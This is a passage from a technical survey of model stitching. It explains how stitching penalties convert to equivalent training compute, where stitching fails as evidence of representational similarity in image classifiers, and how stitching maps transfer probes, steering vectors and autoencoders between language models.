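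The same penalty is equivalent to more training compute when the receiver is better, because better models improve less with each doubling of compute. The table uses the same curve and a penalty of 0.10 nats.

| Intact loss | Reducible loss | Equivalent compute after stitching |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30 | 2.60 | 47% |
| 3.00 | 1.30 | 23% |
| 2.35 | 0.65 | 6% |

The main advantage of the conversion is that it accounts for the same difficulty as in the accuracy example, where five points are harder to regain at 95% than at 60%.

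The main disadvantage is that the result depends on the fitted curve, especially its exponent. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of formula to measure the harm from repeated training documents. Its fit to six small models gave γ = 0.317. With that exponent, the invented stitched model would match a model trained with 79% of the compute instead of 23%. In the paper's worst case, repetition raised the loss by about 0.08 nats, equivalent to losing a third of the training compute.

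For small penalties, the result depends mainly on the curve's slope near the receiver. Multiplying compute by e lowers the loss by about γ(L − E), which is 0.065 nats for the invented model, or 0.045 nats per doubling. A penalty of 0.10 nats therefore corresponds to a little over two doublings of compute. A curve with the same slope at that point but no irreducible loss gives 22%, almost the same answer. Shilov and colleagues fitted a curve without E, which is acceptable if it fits the losses in the relevant range but becomes unreliable far outside it.

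Near the irreducible loss, small errors have large effects on the estimate of equivalent compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues calculate that, with their exponent, a 1% change in the reducible loss changes the equivalent compute by about 3%. With an exponent of 0.05, the change would be about 20%. The conversion is least certain for the best models, because these are closest to the irreducible loss. Their formula puts the largest model, with 344 million parameters, 0.56 nats above it and the smallest, with 34 million, 2.4 nats above it. The researchers write that their smaller models are closer and so less certain, which contradicts this formula.

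In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple components and measured the model's loss with various components partly or fully removed. The intact model's loss was 2.71. They then looked up the point in the original model's training at which its loss matched that of the altered model, so they didn't have to fit a curve.

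| Loss after replacement | Penalty in nats | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

The first 0.01 nats of added loss are equivalent to losing more than a sixth of the training compute. This may be partly because training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the loss quickly. A half-finished run therefore has a higher loss than a completed run with half the compute. If the learning rate was lowered in this way here, the percentages are higher than a scaling law fitted to completed runs would give.

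Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one earlier method with a reported score of this kind, the autoencoder of Gao and colleagues. They consider their own scores of 8% to 27% favourable compared with its 10%, because they replaced the whole model rather than one layer. They note that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well. Another reason for caution is the difference in scale, since the autoencoder was applied to GPT-4 and their own method to a model with 67 million parameters.

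None of these conversions involves two separately trained networks, but the arithmetic would be the same for them. The conversion matches models by average loss, so a stitched model could match a model with a quarter of the training and still fail on different kinds of text.

### The penalty as usable information

The result in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (January 2026) that a penalty in nats is an amount of information depends on what counts as information. Ordinary mutual information measures everything that a representation Z reveals about a label Y, however hard it is to extract. Usable information, which Yilun Xu and co-authors introduced in 2020, counts only what a chosen set of predictors can extract. This set is called the predictive family, 𝒱. The definition needs two losses:

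- H(Y | ∅) is the lowest cross-entropy that a predictor in 𝒱 can reach without seeing any input.
- H(Y | Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that a predictor in 𝒱 can reach from Z.

The usable information from Z about Y is the difference, H(Y | ∅) − H(Y | Z).

In the four-input example, the amount of usable information depends heavily on 𝒱. The task is to predict the sign of u₂, which is positive for half the inputs, so the loss without any input is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Let 𝒱 contain the predictors that turn an affine function of the activations into a probability. With A's activations, these predictors can bring the loss as close to zero as desired, so A provides 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, of usable information. With B's activations, they cannot reduce the loss, so B provides none. B's activations still contain 1 bit of ordinary mutual information about the sign, because they are different for every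 input. That whole bit becomes usable if the predictors can also multiply activations together.

The stitching result is about how much usable information a receiver's representation Z₂ adds when a sender's representation Z₁ is already available. The receiver's later layers h are fixed, and the predictive family contains h and every composition of h with an allowed stitching layer s.

1. With Z₁ alone, the only available predictors are the stitched networks. Let a be the lowest cross-entropy among them.
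2. With both representations, the intact receiver is also available. Let b be its cross-entropy. No predictor in the family reads both representations at once, so the best loss is the smaller of a and b.
3. The information that Z₂ adds is therefore a − min(a, b), which is a − b if the stitched network is worse than the receiver and zero otherwise.

The stitching penalty in nats is a − b. Since b is fixed, fitting the stitching layer by cross-entropy directly reduces this penalty. In the invented language model, if the stitching layer is the best possible, the receiver's representation adds 0.10 nats of usable information per token.

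The proof is correct, but the result follows almost directly from the choice of predictor family, since step 2 rules out predictors that combine the two representations. Suppose the label is plus or minus with equal probability, and each representation is a noisy copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Either representation alone gives a loss of 0.33 nats, so replacing one with the other doesn't increase the loss. But a predictor that uses both has a loss of only 0.18 nats, so each representation provides 0.15 nats of information about the label that the other lacks.

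This example contradicts a stronger claim in the same paper, that when stitching layers are unrestricted and later layers are optimal, two representations contain identical information about the labels if and only if each can replace the other perfectly. The error in the proof is the step from equal losses to shared information. Zero penalty in both directions shows that the representations are equally useful to these receivers, but possibly for different reasons.

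### From representational to functional similarity

The paper defines the similarity of two representations by how well an allowed map can reconstruct each from the other. Its score is R², the fraction of variance reconstructed, in whichever direction is lower. When the allowed maps were rotations with rescaling, this score explained 94% of the variation in CKA across pairs of layers in fully connected networks, 91% of the variation in RSA and 65% in SVCCA.

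Perfect reconstruction implies functional similarity. If s(Z₁) = Z₂ for every input, the receiver's later layers get their usual activations and produce their usual outputs, so the penalty is zero on every task those layers can do. This requires the stitching layer to come from the same family of maps as the reconstruction.

The reverse does not hold, because a task requires only the information that determines its labels. Two networks can each keep that information and discard different details of the input. In the four-input example, B can replace A without loss when the task is to predict the sign of u₁, even though B cannot reconstruct A's second unit.

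The guarantee also holds only for perfect reconstruction, and a score near 1 can come with a large accuracy penalty. Suppose the two networks still share the unit √3·u₁, but A's second unit is 0.1·u₂ and B's is 0.1·u₃. Then R² is 3/3.01, or 0.997, and CKA is above 0.9999. But an affine stitching layer loses 25 points on the sign of u₂, because A's later layers use the sign of the unit regardless of its size. In the paper's experiments, which cover only supervised image classifiers, high representational similarity nearly always came with a high accuracy ratio. This suggests that trained classifiers seldom depend on such low-variance directions.

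### What a penalty depends on

In accuracy, nats or training compute, the penalty measures a practical effect of making the substitution. It can depend on which representation replaces the other, and zero means no loss regardless of the layers' widths. GULP is also in units of prediction, but it gives the same value in both directions.

However, each result applies only to a particular task, dataset, receiver and family of stitching layers. The noisy-copy example and the two tasks on the four inputs show how the result depends on the task, and the table of equivalent compute shows how it depends on the receiver.

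Shilov and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the evaluation data. After deleting biology from a language model, they converted its loss to compute separately on three sets of Wikipedia articles. On biology articles, the model matched one trained with 99% less compute. The reduction was 38% on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and 5% on general knowledge. (The 99% is an extrapolation, since the smallest model used to fit their scaling law used 1.8% of the largest one's compute.) A single average over all the articles would have depended mostly on how many of them were about biology.

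A more expressive family of stitching layers can perform worse. Mai and colleagues compared three families on large image networks: a linear layer, a small nonlinear network applied to each token separately, and the sender's own next layer with a few trainable weights added, which can also move information between tokens. The small nonlinear network generally did best. It beat the linear layer, as expected, but it also often beat the third family, which is more expressive. Mai and colleagues suggest that an imperfect match may help by letting the stitched network combine information from both models. A simpler possible explanation is that the third family does not contain the second, so nothing guarantees it a lower loss, and gradient descent may not find its best member.

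## When a small accuracy loss does not show similar representations

A low stitching penalty means that a receiver loses little accuracy by using another network's layers. Bansal and colleagues concluded from low penalties that good networks learn similar representations. Several groups have since tested this inference by stitching layers that most researchers would not call similar, such as layers from opposite ends of a network or from networks that respond to different features of an image. Many of these combinations also had a penalty of zero or less.

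### Late layers into early ones

In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues stitched layers at different depths, whereas earlier work had mostly joined corresponding layers. They trained 16 small residual networks, each with 10 to 18 layers, to more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every residual block of the sender into every block of the receiver. Later blocks have smaller activation grids, so the stitching layer also had to shrink or enlarge the grid.

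Each sender layer worked well with every receiver layer at the same or a smaller relative depth, although the researchers had expected high accuracy only between layers at about the same depth. Accuracy was near 90% even when a late sender layer fed one of the receiver's first blocks. Early sender layers did not work with late receiver layers. The pattern was the same when an 18-layer and a 34-layer network were stitched together. With an untrained sender or receiver, accuracy was low for most pairs of layers, so the stitching layer was not solving the task alone.

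Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may keep more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or the stitching layer may produce activations that differ from the receiver's own but still lead to the right class.

An example shows that the second explanation is possible. Suppose the sender's late layer gathers the images of each class into a tight cluster, and the ten cluster centres are affinely independent, which is possible in nine or more dimensions. An affine map can then send the centres to any ten sets of activations in the receiver. If the receiver assigns each set to the right class, the stitched network makes no mistakes. Yet its stitching layer outputs only about ten different values, whereas the receiver's early layer normally gives a different value for every image. A 1 × 1 convolution has less freedom because it applies the same map at every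 position, but it can use clusters in the same way.

To find out which explanation was right, Hernandez and colleagues measured how far the stitching layer's output was from the receiver's normal activations. For comparison, they trained a second stitching layer solely to reproduce those activations. The first layer's output was usually further away than the second's, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had expected, so they left the question open.

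### Activations the receiver never produces

András Balogh and Márk Jelasity answered it more directly in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 images, and first ran two checks. The check between networks is the familiar one, which requires finding a layer's counterpart in a network with a different seed. The check within a network is easier, because each layer only has to be more similar to itself than to any other layer.

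The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer. A random choice would be right 12.5% of the time for ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, and 8.3% for ViT-Ti, which has twelve.

| Measure | Within ResNet-18 | Within ViT-Ti | Between ResNet-18s | Between ViT-Tis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching, accuracy | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
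| Direct matching, remaining error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

CKA, Procrustes, PWCCA and the remaining error of direct matching always reach their best possible value when a layer is compared with itself, so they automatically pass a check that each layer in a network is most similar to itself. Task loss matching has no such guarantee. Its failures are also less serious than they sound, because many pairs of layers had relative accuracies close to 1, so tiny differences decided which layer ranked first. The check mainly shows that the accuracy of a stitched network barely distinguishes between layers.

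When a layer was stitched to itself, training started from the identity map, so the training must have caused the failures. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that training pushed the activations outside the range the receiver normally produces. To test this, they built a detector for each layer in four steps.

1. Record the receiver's own activations at the layer for ordinary images, and train a separate network to classify the images from them.
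2. For each input, compute the energy −log Σ exp(zᵢ), where the zᵢ are this network's output scores for the ten classes. One very high score gives a very low energy.
3. Train the network further so that normal activations get an energy below −25 and activations from a large collection of unrelated images get one above −7.
4. Feed in the stitching layer's output and compare its energies with those of normal activations.

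The result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. At 0.5 the detector does no better than chance, and at 1 it separates the two kinds of activation completely.

After task loss matching, most pairs of layers scored close to 1, even though nearly all the stitched networks were accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some later layers got abnormal activations even when stitched to themselves. After direct matching, the stitched activations looked normal wherever accuracy was high. Differences in grid size did not cause these results, since a ResNet with the same grid size throughout gave the same ones.

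The detector shows that the activations are unusual, but not that this affects the receiver's computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many ways of editing a network's activations take them outside their natural distribution, and that this can be harmless or harmful depending on how the later layers respond. For example, a shift along a direction that has no effect on the later layers is harmless. A stitched network with no penalty classifies its test images as well as the receiver does, so the unusual activations have not reduced its accuracy. But they make that accuracy weaker evidence that the sender's activations resemble the receiver's.

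### Direct matching as a measure of similarity

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching instead. They used the rank-correlation method of Ding and colleagues to compare it with similarity indices on ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti networks trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers and ImageNet. In the sensitivity test, they reduced a layer to fewer and fewer dimensions and checked whether a measure tracked the resulting loss of probe accuracy. In the specificity test, they compared layers at all depths between networks trained from different seeds. Here a measure should vary with differences in probe accuracy but not with the seed.

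The table gives the average Spearman correlation over the six combinations of network and dataset, with the range in brackets. Correlations that were not significant count as zero.

| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, accuracy | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.92) | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.98) |
| Direct matching, remaining error | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.91) | 0.64 (0 to 0.98) |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.90) | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.99) |
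| PWCCA | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.95) | 0.74 (0.42 to 0.91) |
| Procrustes | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.86) | 0.65 (0 to 0.99) |

Direct-matching accuracy is the only measure that does well throughout. Part of its advantage may come from the choice of behaviour, since the tests compare one kind of accuracy with another. The tests also leave out task loss matching, so the evidence against that method comes only from the layer checks and the detector. But for vision transformers with different seeds, direct matching found the corresponding layer only 11.9% of the time, barely above chance.

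Direct matching can also fail to find a translation that exists. Hernandez and colleagues trained stitching layers to reproduce the receiver's activations. These layers did not reach high task accuracy even after 30 passes through the data, compared with four for layers trained on the task. The researchers attribute this to the layers having no information about which directions matter to the receiver. Direct matching also failed at several cuts in Csiszárik and colleagues' ResNet-20, probably for the same reason.

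Direct matching can therefore understate similarity, while task loss matching can overstate it. Good accuracy after direct matching is evidence that the activations correspond, because the fit did not use the labels. Poor accuracy after careful task loss matching is evidence that they do not correspond, and Balogh and Jelasity also accept this use of the method. If task loss matching succeeds and direct matching fails, the receiver can use the sender's layers, but the results do not settle whether the representations are similar.

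### Networks that rely on different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) controlled what each network could learn. They put handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset on coloured backgrounds and made four training sets.

| Training set | Digit | Background colour | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Present | Determined by the digit | Digit and colour agree |
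| Digit | Present | Random | Digit |
| Colour | Present, but random | Present | Colour |
| Colour-Only | Absent | Present | Colour |

They trained ResNet-18 networks on each set, then trained and tested the stitching layers on the Correlated images. The table gives accuracy on those images when the networks are cut before the first residual block, averaged over five starting points.

| Network | On its own | As sender, with the Digit network as receiver | As receiver, with the Digit network as sender |
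|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The Digit network has to recognise shapes, because colour did not predict the label in its training. Yet it does better with the early layers of a network that learned only colours than with its own. Every sender also had a negative penalty at the four later cuts.

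These figures also cast doubt on using stitching to rank representations. The Colour-Only sender improves the Digit receiver from 97.8% to 99.9%, which suggests that the Colour-Only layers are better, but the Digit sender improves the Colour-Only receiver from 68.6% to 98.5%, which suggests that the Digit layers are. Smith and colleagues call this a contradiction. A control used by Mai and colleagues, which inserts the same trainable layer into the receiver alone, removes much of it. The Digit network reaches 99.5% with that layer, so the Colour-Only sender adds only 0.4 points.

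The four-input example shows that the choice of images matters as much as the choice of method. Here, the sign of u₂ stands for the digit and the sign of u₃ for the colour.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (u₂) | + | − | + | − |
| Colour (u₃) | + | − | − | + |

Suppose one network has the single unit u₂ and another has the single unit u₃. In the Correlated images, digit and colour always agree, as they do for inputs 1 and 2. On those two inputs, the networks have identical activations, so the penalty is zero, direct matching leaves no error, and CKA is 1. Across all four inputs, CKA is 0, and no affine stitching layer gets more than half the digits right from the colour unit. When two cues always agree in the data, neither stitching nor a similarity index can show which one a unit follows. Real layers hold more than one cue, so an index might still detect other differences,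 but Smith and colleagues did not test any indices.

### Stitching without any shared information

A Colour-Only network might still pass on some information about shapes, since even random filters do. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images they used for stitching. The receiver had learned from greyscale images of digits and was 99.0% accurate on them. It reached 100% at every cut when it was stitched to a Colour-Only sender and tested on plain coloured images. Its later layers sorted colours into the classes they had learned for digits.

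They also replaced the sender with random numbers. For each class, they drew one random pattern of activations and made 6,000 noisy copies of it. The Digit receiver classified these as accurately as it had classified real images. When they increased the noise so that the clusters spread out, a grey-digit receiver's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. In another test, they stitched networks to themselves with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitched networks learned the new labels at most cuts, though the grey-digit network lost some accuracy at early cuts.

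Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching works when the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent. Stitching still worked when they put a strong penalty on the stitching layer's weights. Their tests on larger ResNet-50 networks show where this explanation holds. The stylised images keep an object's shape but replace its texture, and the birdsong network classifies sound recordings that have been converted into images of their frequencies. Each accuracy is measured against the labels of the sender's data, and the last column gives the reference accuracy that the stitched network has to match.

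| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Linear layer | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into stylised | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised into ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
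| Random clusters into ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

The birdsong result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stitched network passes the reference only at the last cut, where stitching amounts to a linear probe on the sender. The 88.4% therefore does not show what the birdsong network learned. The random clusters are stronger evidence, because they reach 96.6% with several nonlinear blocks of the receiver still in place. The stylised sender fails at every cut, so stitching does not succeed for every combination.

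Most of these experiments also depart from the usual procedure, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, because they train the stitching layer on a task that the receiver cannot already do. The exceptions are the test on Correlated images and the ImageNet sender with the stylised receiver, which alone is 60.2% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In one of the other experiments, an untrained sender also reaches 100% on the plain coloured images at every cut, so by that control the zero penalty is not evidence of shared learning. Smith and colleagues reply that researchers do not treat the control as a requirement, and that the untrained sender's success supports their explanation, because colours stay well separated even after random filters. The control is less decisive on the Correlated images, where untrained ResNet-18 senders beat the Digit receiver's own accuracy but trained ones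 did better still. In a VGG19 network, an older convolutional design, an untrained sender did better than the receiver's own layers.

### Testing what the sender ignores

Ordinary stitching tests only inputs from the dataset. To address this, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes also searching for inputs that the sender does not distinguish, and checking whether the receiver distinguishes them.

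1. For each training image x, start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
2. Train the stitching layer on the x′ images. The target is the receiver's own response to x′, not the label of x.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images and compare its output with the receiver's.

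In the example with digits and colours, the sender with the colour unit responds identically to inputs 1 and 4, and to inputs 2 and 3. Suppose the dataset contains only inputs 1 and 2, and step 1 returns either member of each pair at random. The digit receiver then outputs plus for half of the substitutes for input 1 and minus for the rest. The stitching layer receives the same value for inputs 1 and 4, so it can do no better than chance. The method thus detects a difference that inputs 1 and 2 alone could not reveal.

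Step 2 can use the receiver's output probabilities, its activations at the cut (direct matching), or its activations at the cut and at later layers up to the one before the classifier. True labels would not work here, because they do not depend on how the receiver responds to x′. In ordinary stitching, by contrast, Csiszárik and colleagues found little difference between true labels and the receiver's outputs.

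The score is an agreement probability instead of an accuracy. If g and h are the class probabilities from the receiver and the stitched network, it is the average of

g·h / max(g·g, h·h)

If the receiver assigns two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the stitched network assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.58/0.82, or 0.71, although both networks choose the same class. The score therefore detects changes that accuracy misses, but it can't be read simply as mistakes per hundred inputs.

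Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four kinds of sender into one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a network with a different seed, a self-supervised network, and a network that had learned to rely on coloured pixels added to the images to indicate the class. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver at deep cuts, whichever target was used to train the stitching layer, so even direct matching did not reveal the pixel shortcut there. With the new method, agreement for the shortcut network quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. It fell more gradually for the self-supervised network and more gradually still for the one with a different seed.

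Another experiment tested whether the stitching layer itself exploits clues that neither network had learned. It added pixels that reveal the class to the stitching images and measured how much agreement depended on them. Ordinary stitching relied on these pixels whichever training target was used. The new method greatly reduced this reliance, often to almost nothing.

Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that ordinary networks are functionally similar to robust networks, which are trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Using the method, Athanasiadis and colleagues instead found clear differences between the two kinds of network. Agreement was highest between two robust networks.

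Athanasiadis and colleagues also calculated CKA on ordinary test images and on images made as in step 1. CKA detected differences on the new images that it had missed on the ordinary ones, so the same repair improves CKA. But the repaired CKA could still differ considerably from the repaired stitching score, and they add that CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

The main doubt about the method is that its images start as noise, and ordinary networks are known to vary in which differences between such images they ignore. This may be why even two networks that differ only in their seed lose agreement. The loss matters if strange inputs are a concern, but less if the networks will only be used on ordinary photographs. The method also checks only what the sender ignores. A sender that distinguishes every input passes this part of the test even if the receiver ignores much more, so a full comparison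 needs both directions. The version that used the receiver's output probabilities as its target also failed a basic check, because stitching a large vision transformer to itself did not recover the identity map.

### Exchanging only the part that matters

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) gives two other reasons why stitching can succeed too easily. The stitching layer can use directions in the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's behaviour. Because the layer replaces all the receiver's activations, it also needs to find only one suitable state for each output, without reproducing the normal variation around that state.

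His alternative fits one rotation per network to separate the directions that affect behaviour from the rest. It then exchanges only those that affect behaviour, within each network and both ways between networks, and reports the accuracy of the worst exchange. Comparing n networks requires fitting n rotations, whereas stitching requires fitting n(n − 1) layers.

Grant tested this on small recurrent networks that read 1 to 20 symbols and then had to output the same number. Ordinary stitching worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 matrix, which lets only two directions through, while the exchange needed about four. When he compared a recurrent network with a transformer, CKA and RSA suggested some similarity between their hidden states, but the exchange mostly failed. The recurrent network carries a running count from step to step, while the transformer recomputes it each time, so a stored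 count from one is of little use to the other.

### What a penalty establishes

The researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "similar". Hernandez and colleagues still defend functional similarity after their own surprising result. They argue that researchers understand tasks much better than geometric properties of activations, and that representations which serve similar purposes encode similar information in some sense. Smith and colleagues reject the second claim, and would not call two bird classifiers similar if one identifies birds by shape and the other by plumage. Balogh and Jelasity also expect a similarity measure to distinguish early layers from late ones, because they do different jobs.

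None of these experiments refutes the penalty as a measure of whether a receiver can use a sender's layers. It still measures the extra mistakes on inputs like those in the dataset, even if the activations in between are abnormal. Similarity can be a poor guide for this purpose. *KLAS* (2026) tested which measures find the best places to join a small image transformer to a larger one. Choices based on CKA overlapped with the best joins by only 5.5%, compared with 88.9% for a score based on KL divergence.

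A low penalty is much weaker evidence that two networks rely on the same information. It shows that the sender's activations separate the classes well enough for a simple map and the receiver's later layers to label them. The sender could be separating them by shape, colour or, in the extreme case, a random pattern. A more demanding task narrows the possibilities. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* treats representational similarity as the limiting case, in which the task is to reconstruct the whole input. A Colour-Only sender has no penalty for classifying Correlated images, but it would have one for redrawing a digit on a random background if it had discarded the shape.

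A low penalty for one pair of layers is hardly evidence that they have the same role, because a late sender layer can work in many earlier positions. The researcher would have to show that the penalty is clearly higher for other pairs, and in these image classifiers it often was not. A high penalty is more informative on all three questions, provided it stays high after the researcher has tried several starting points and tuned the fit well.

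## Substitution in language models and vision foundation models

The obvious score for a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images is its accuracy on CIFAR-10, but large pretrained models have no such single score. A language model's loss depends on the text it predicts. A vision foundation model, a large image network pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks, makes no predictions until someone adds an output layer for a particular task. Researchers who stitch these models have to choose what to measure and what to fit the stitching layer to, and their choices have differed.

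### An early comparison of GeLU and SoLU models

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stitched together small language models with different activation functions, the nonlinear functions that layers apply to their units. The usual choice, GeLU, acts on each unit separately, while SoLU amplifies the largest values in a layer and shrinks the others. SoLU's designers hoped this would make units easier to interpret. SoLU models had performed about as well as GeLU models on a range of tasks.

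Brown and colleagues stitched together language models with three or four layers and 9 to 13 million parameters, fitting an affine stitching layer to the next-token loss on the Pile, a large collection of English text. At every layer, the loss was higher with a SoLU sender and a GeLU receiver than the other way round. CKA gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot detect this difference. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent, and compare the result to the earlier finding that narrow senders do not improve wide receivers.

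As a control, they also stitched each model to itself, where the identity map would give a penalty of zero. The SoLU models had a lower penalty than the GeLU models, which suggests that SoLU receivers are easier to fit. That alone would favour the GeLU-into-SoLU direction. Both mixed combinations had a higher penalty than GeLU stitched to itself, so difficulty in fitting cannot explain the whole penalty, but it may explain part of the difference between directions.

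### Affine maps within a model family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger models of the same family. They worked with the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries for each token and that every layer adds to. If a and b are the two models' vectors for the same token, they fitted an affine map "up" to the larger model and another "down" to the smaller one by minimising

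‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + ‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + ‖up(down(b)) − b‖²

The first two terms are direct matching, and the other two train the maps to undo each other. Chen and colleagues did not use the next-token loss to fit the maps, because that would mean passing gradients through the later layers of both models, which they thought needed more computation than necessary. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and used a similarity index, SVCCA, to choose the layer of the larger one, taking the layer with the highest score.

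The table gives losses in nats per token on web text.

| Models | Intact losses | Smaller into larger | Penalty | Larger into smaller | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 and 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 | 4.21 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 and 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 and 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 | 2.73 | 0.21 |

Chen and colleagues are generous in describing these losses as close to those of the intact models, since a penalty of 0.92 nats raises the larger Gemma model's perplexity from 10.6 to 26.6. The smaller model in each family also provides a baseline that doesn't require a scaling law. Replacing Pythia 160M entirely with Pythia 70M raises the loss by 0.46 nats, whereas replacing only its early layers raises it by 0.85. Every stitched model in the table does worse than the smaller model alone, although for GPT-2 small into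 medium the difference is only 0.01 nats.

These penalties are upper bounds, and fitting the maps to the next-token loss might lower them. Direct matching also cannot show that a sender is better than the receiver's own layers, because it fits the map to the receiver's own activations and a perfect fit gives a penalty of zero. The positive penalties for larger senders therefore do not contradict Bansal and colleagues, who found that better senders can improve weaker receivers.

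### Probes, steering vectors and autoencoders

The same maps can transfer tools built for one model to another. When the 160M model's activations were mapped down to the smaller model's space, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on them, on average over eight yes-or-no classification tasks, as a probe trained on the 160M model itself. Probes that use only a few autoencoder features also transferred on most tasks, but needed retraining for those involving code and language identification.

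Steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues used them to make models answer in a language other than English without being asked, testing 20 languages on 163 prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language, with each model's own vector and with one transferred from the other model.

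| Language | Gemma 2B, own | Gemma 2B, from 9B | Gemma 9B, own | Gemma 9B, from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

Transfer worked better for languages that are common in the web text used to fit the maps. A least-squares fit would produce this pattern, since directions that matter only for rare languages contribute little to the total error. A small average loss can therefore hide the failure of a particular ability. In the French row, the 9B model's own vector mostly failed where the transferred one worked, and the same happened with Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. A model's own vector is therefore not a reliable upper limit for judging the transfer.

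A smaller model's sparse autoencoder can also be used in a larger model by mapping the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, applying the autoencoder and mapping the result back. The transferred autoencoders worked poorly without further training. In Pythia 160M, replacing the real activations with the reconstructions raised the loss by 2.16 nats, compared with 0.36 nats for the original autoencoder in the 70M model. But training that started from the transferred autoencoders needed 30% to 50% less compute to reach about 90% explained variance, not counting the compute used to train the smaller model's autoencoder.

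Chen and colleagues also asked which features transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content, and classed a feature of GPT-2 small as structural if it was active in every version. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to content tended to transfer either well or badly. All of these results come from pairs of models that share a tokenizer.

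### Joining different architectures

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, joined models from two families, Pythia (transformers) and RWKV (recurrent models that summarise earlier tokens in a fixed-size state). They chose versions with the same tokenizer, 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer to make the task as easy as they could.

Their stitching layer, or adapter, is a small nonlinear network with an encoder and a decoder for each model. They trained it to reconstruct each model's activations from a shared space and to map both models' activations for the same token to the same point in that space. To stitch the models, they combined one model's encoder with the other's decoder, but the training loss doesn't directly measure how well this combination works. They trained the adapter on text from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers.

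ARC-Easy and SciQ contain multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, so it tests the adapter on an unfamiliar kind of text.

| Model | ARC-Easy | SciQ | Perplexity, Alpaca | Perplexity, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 65.3% | 81.0% | 5.19 | 16.22 |
| RWKV | 61.8% | 67.0% | 3.42 | 11.33 |
| 5 layers of RWKV, then 27 of Pythia | 59.6% | 70.9% | 6.40 | 93.87 |
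| 5 layers of Pythia, then 27 of RWKV | 62.2% | 69.2% | 3.85 | 45.00 |
| 25 layers of RWKV, then 7 of Pythia | 47.0% | 51.1% | – | – |
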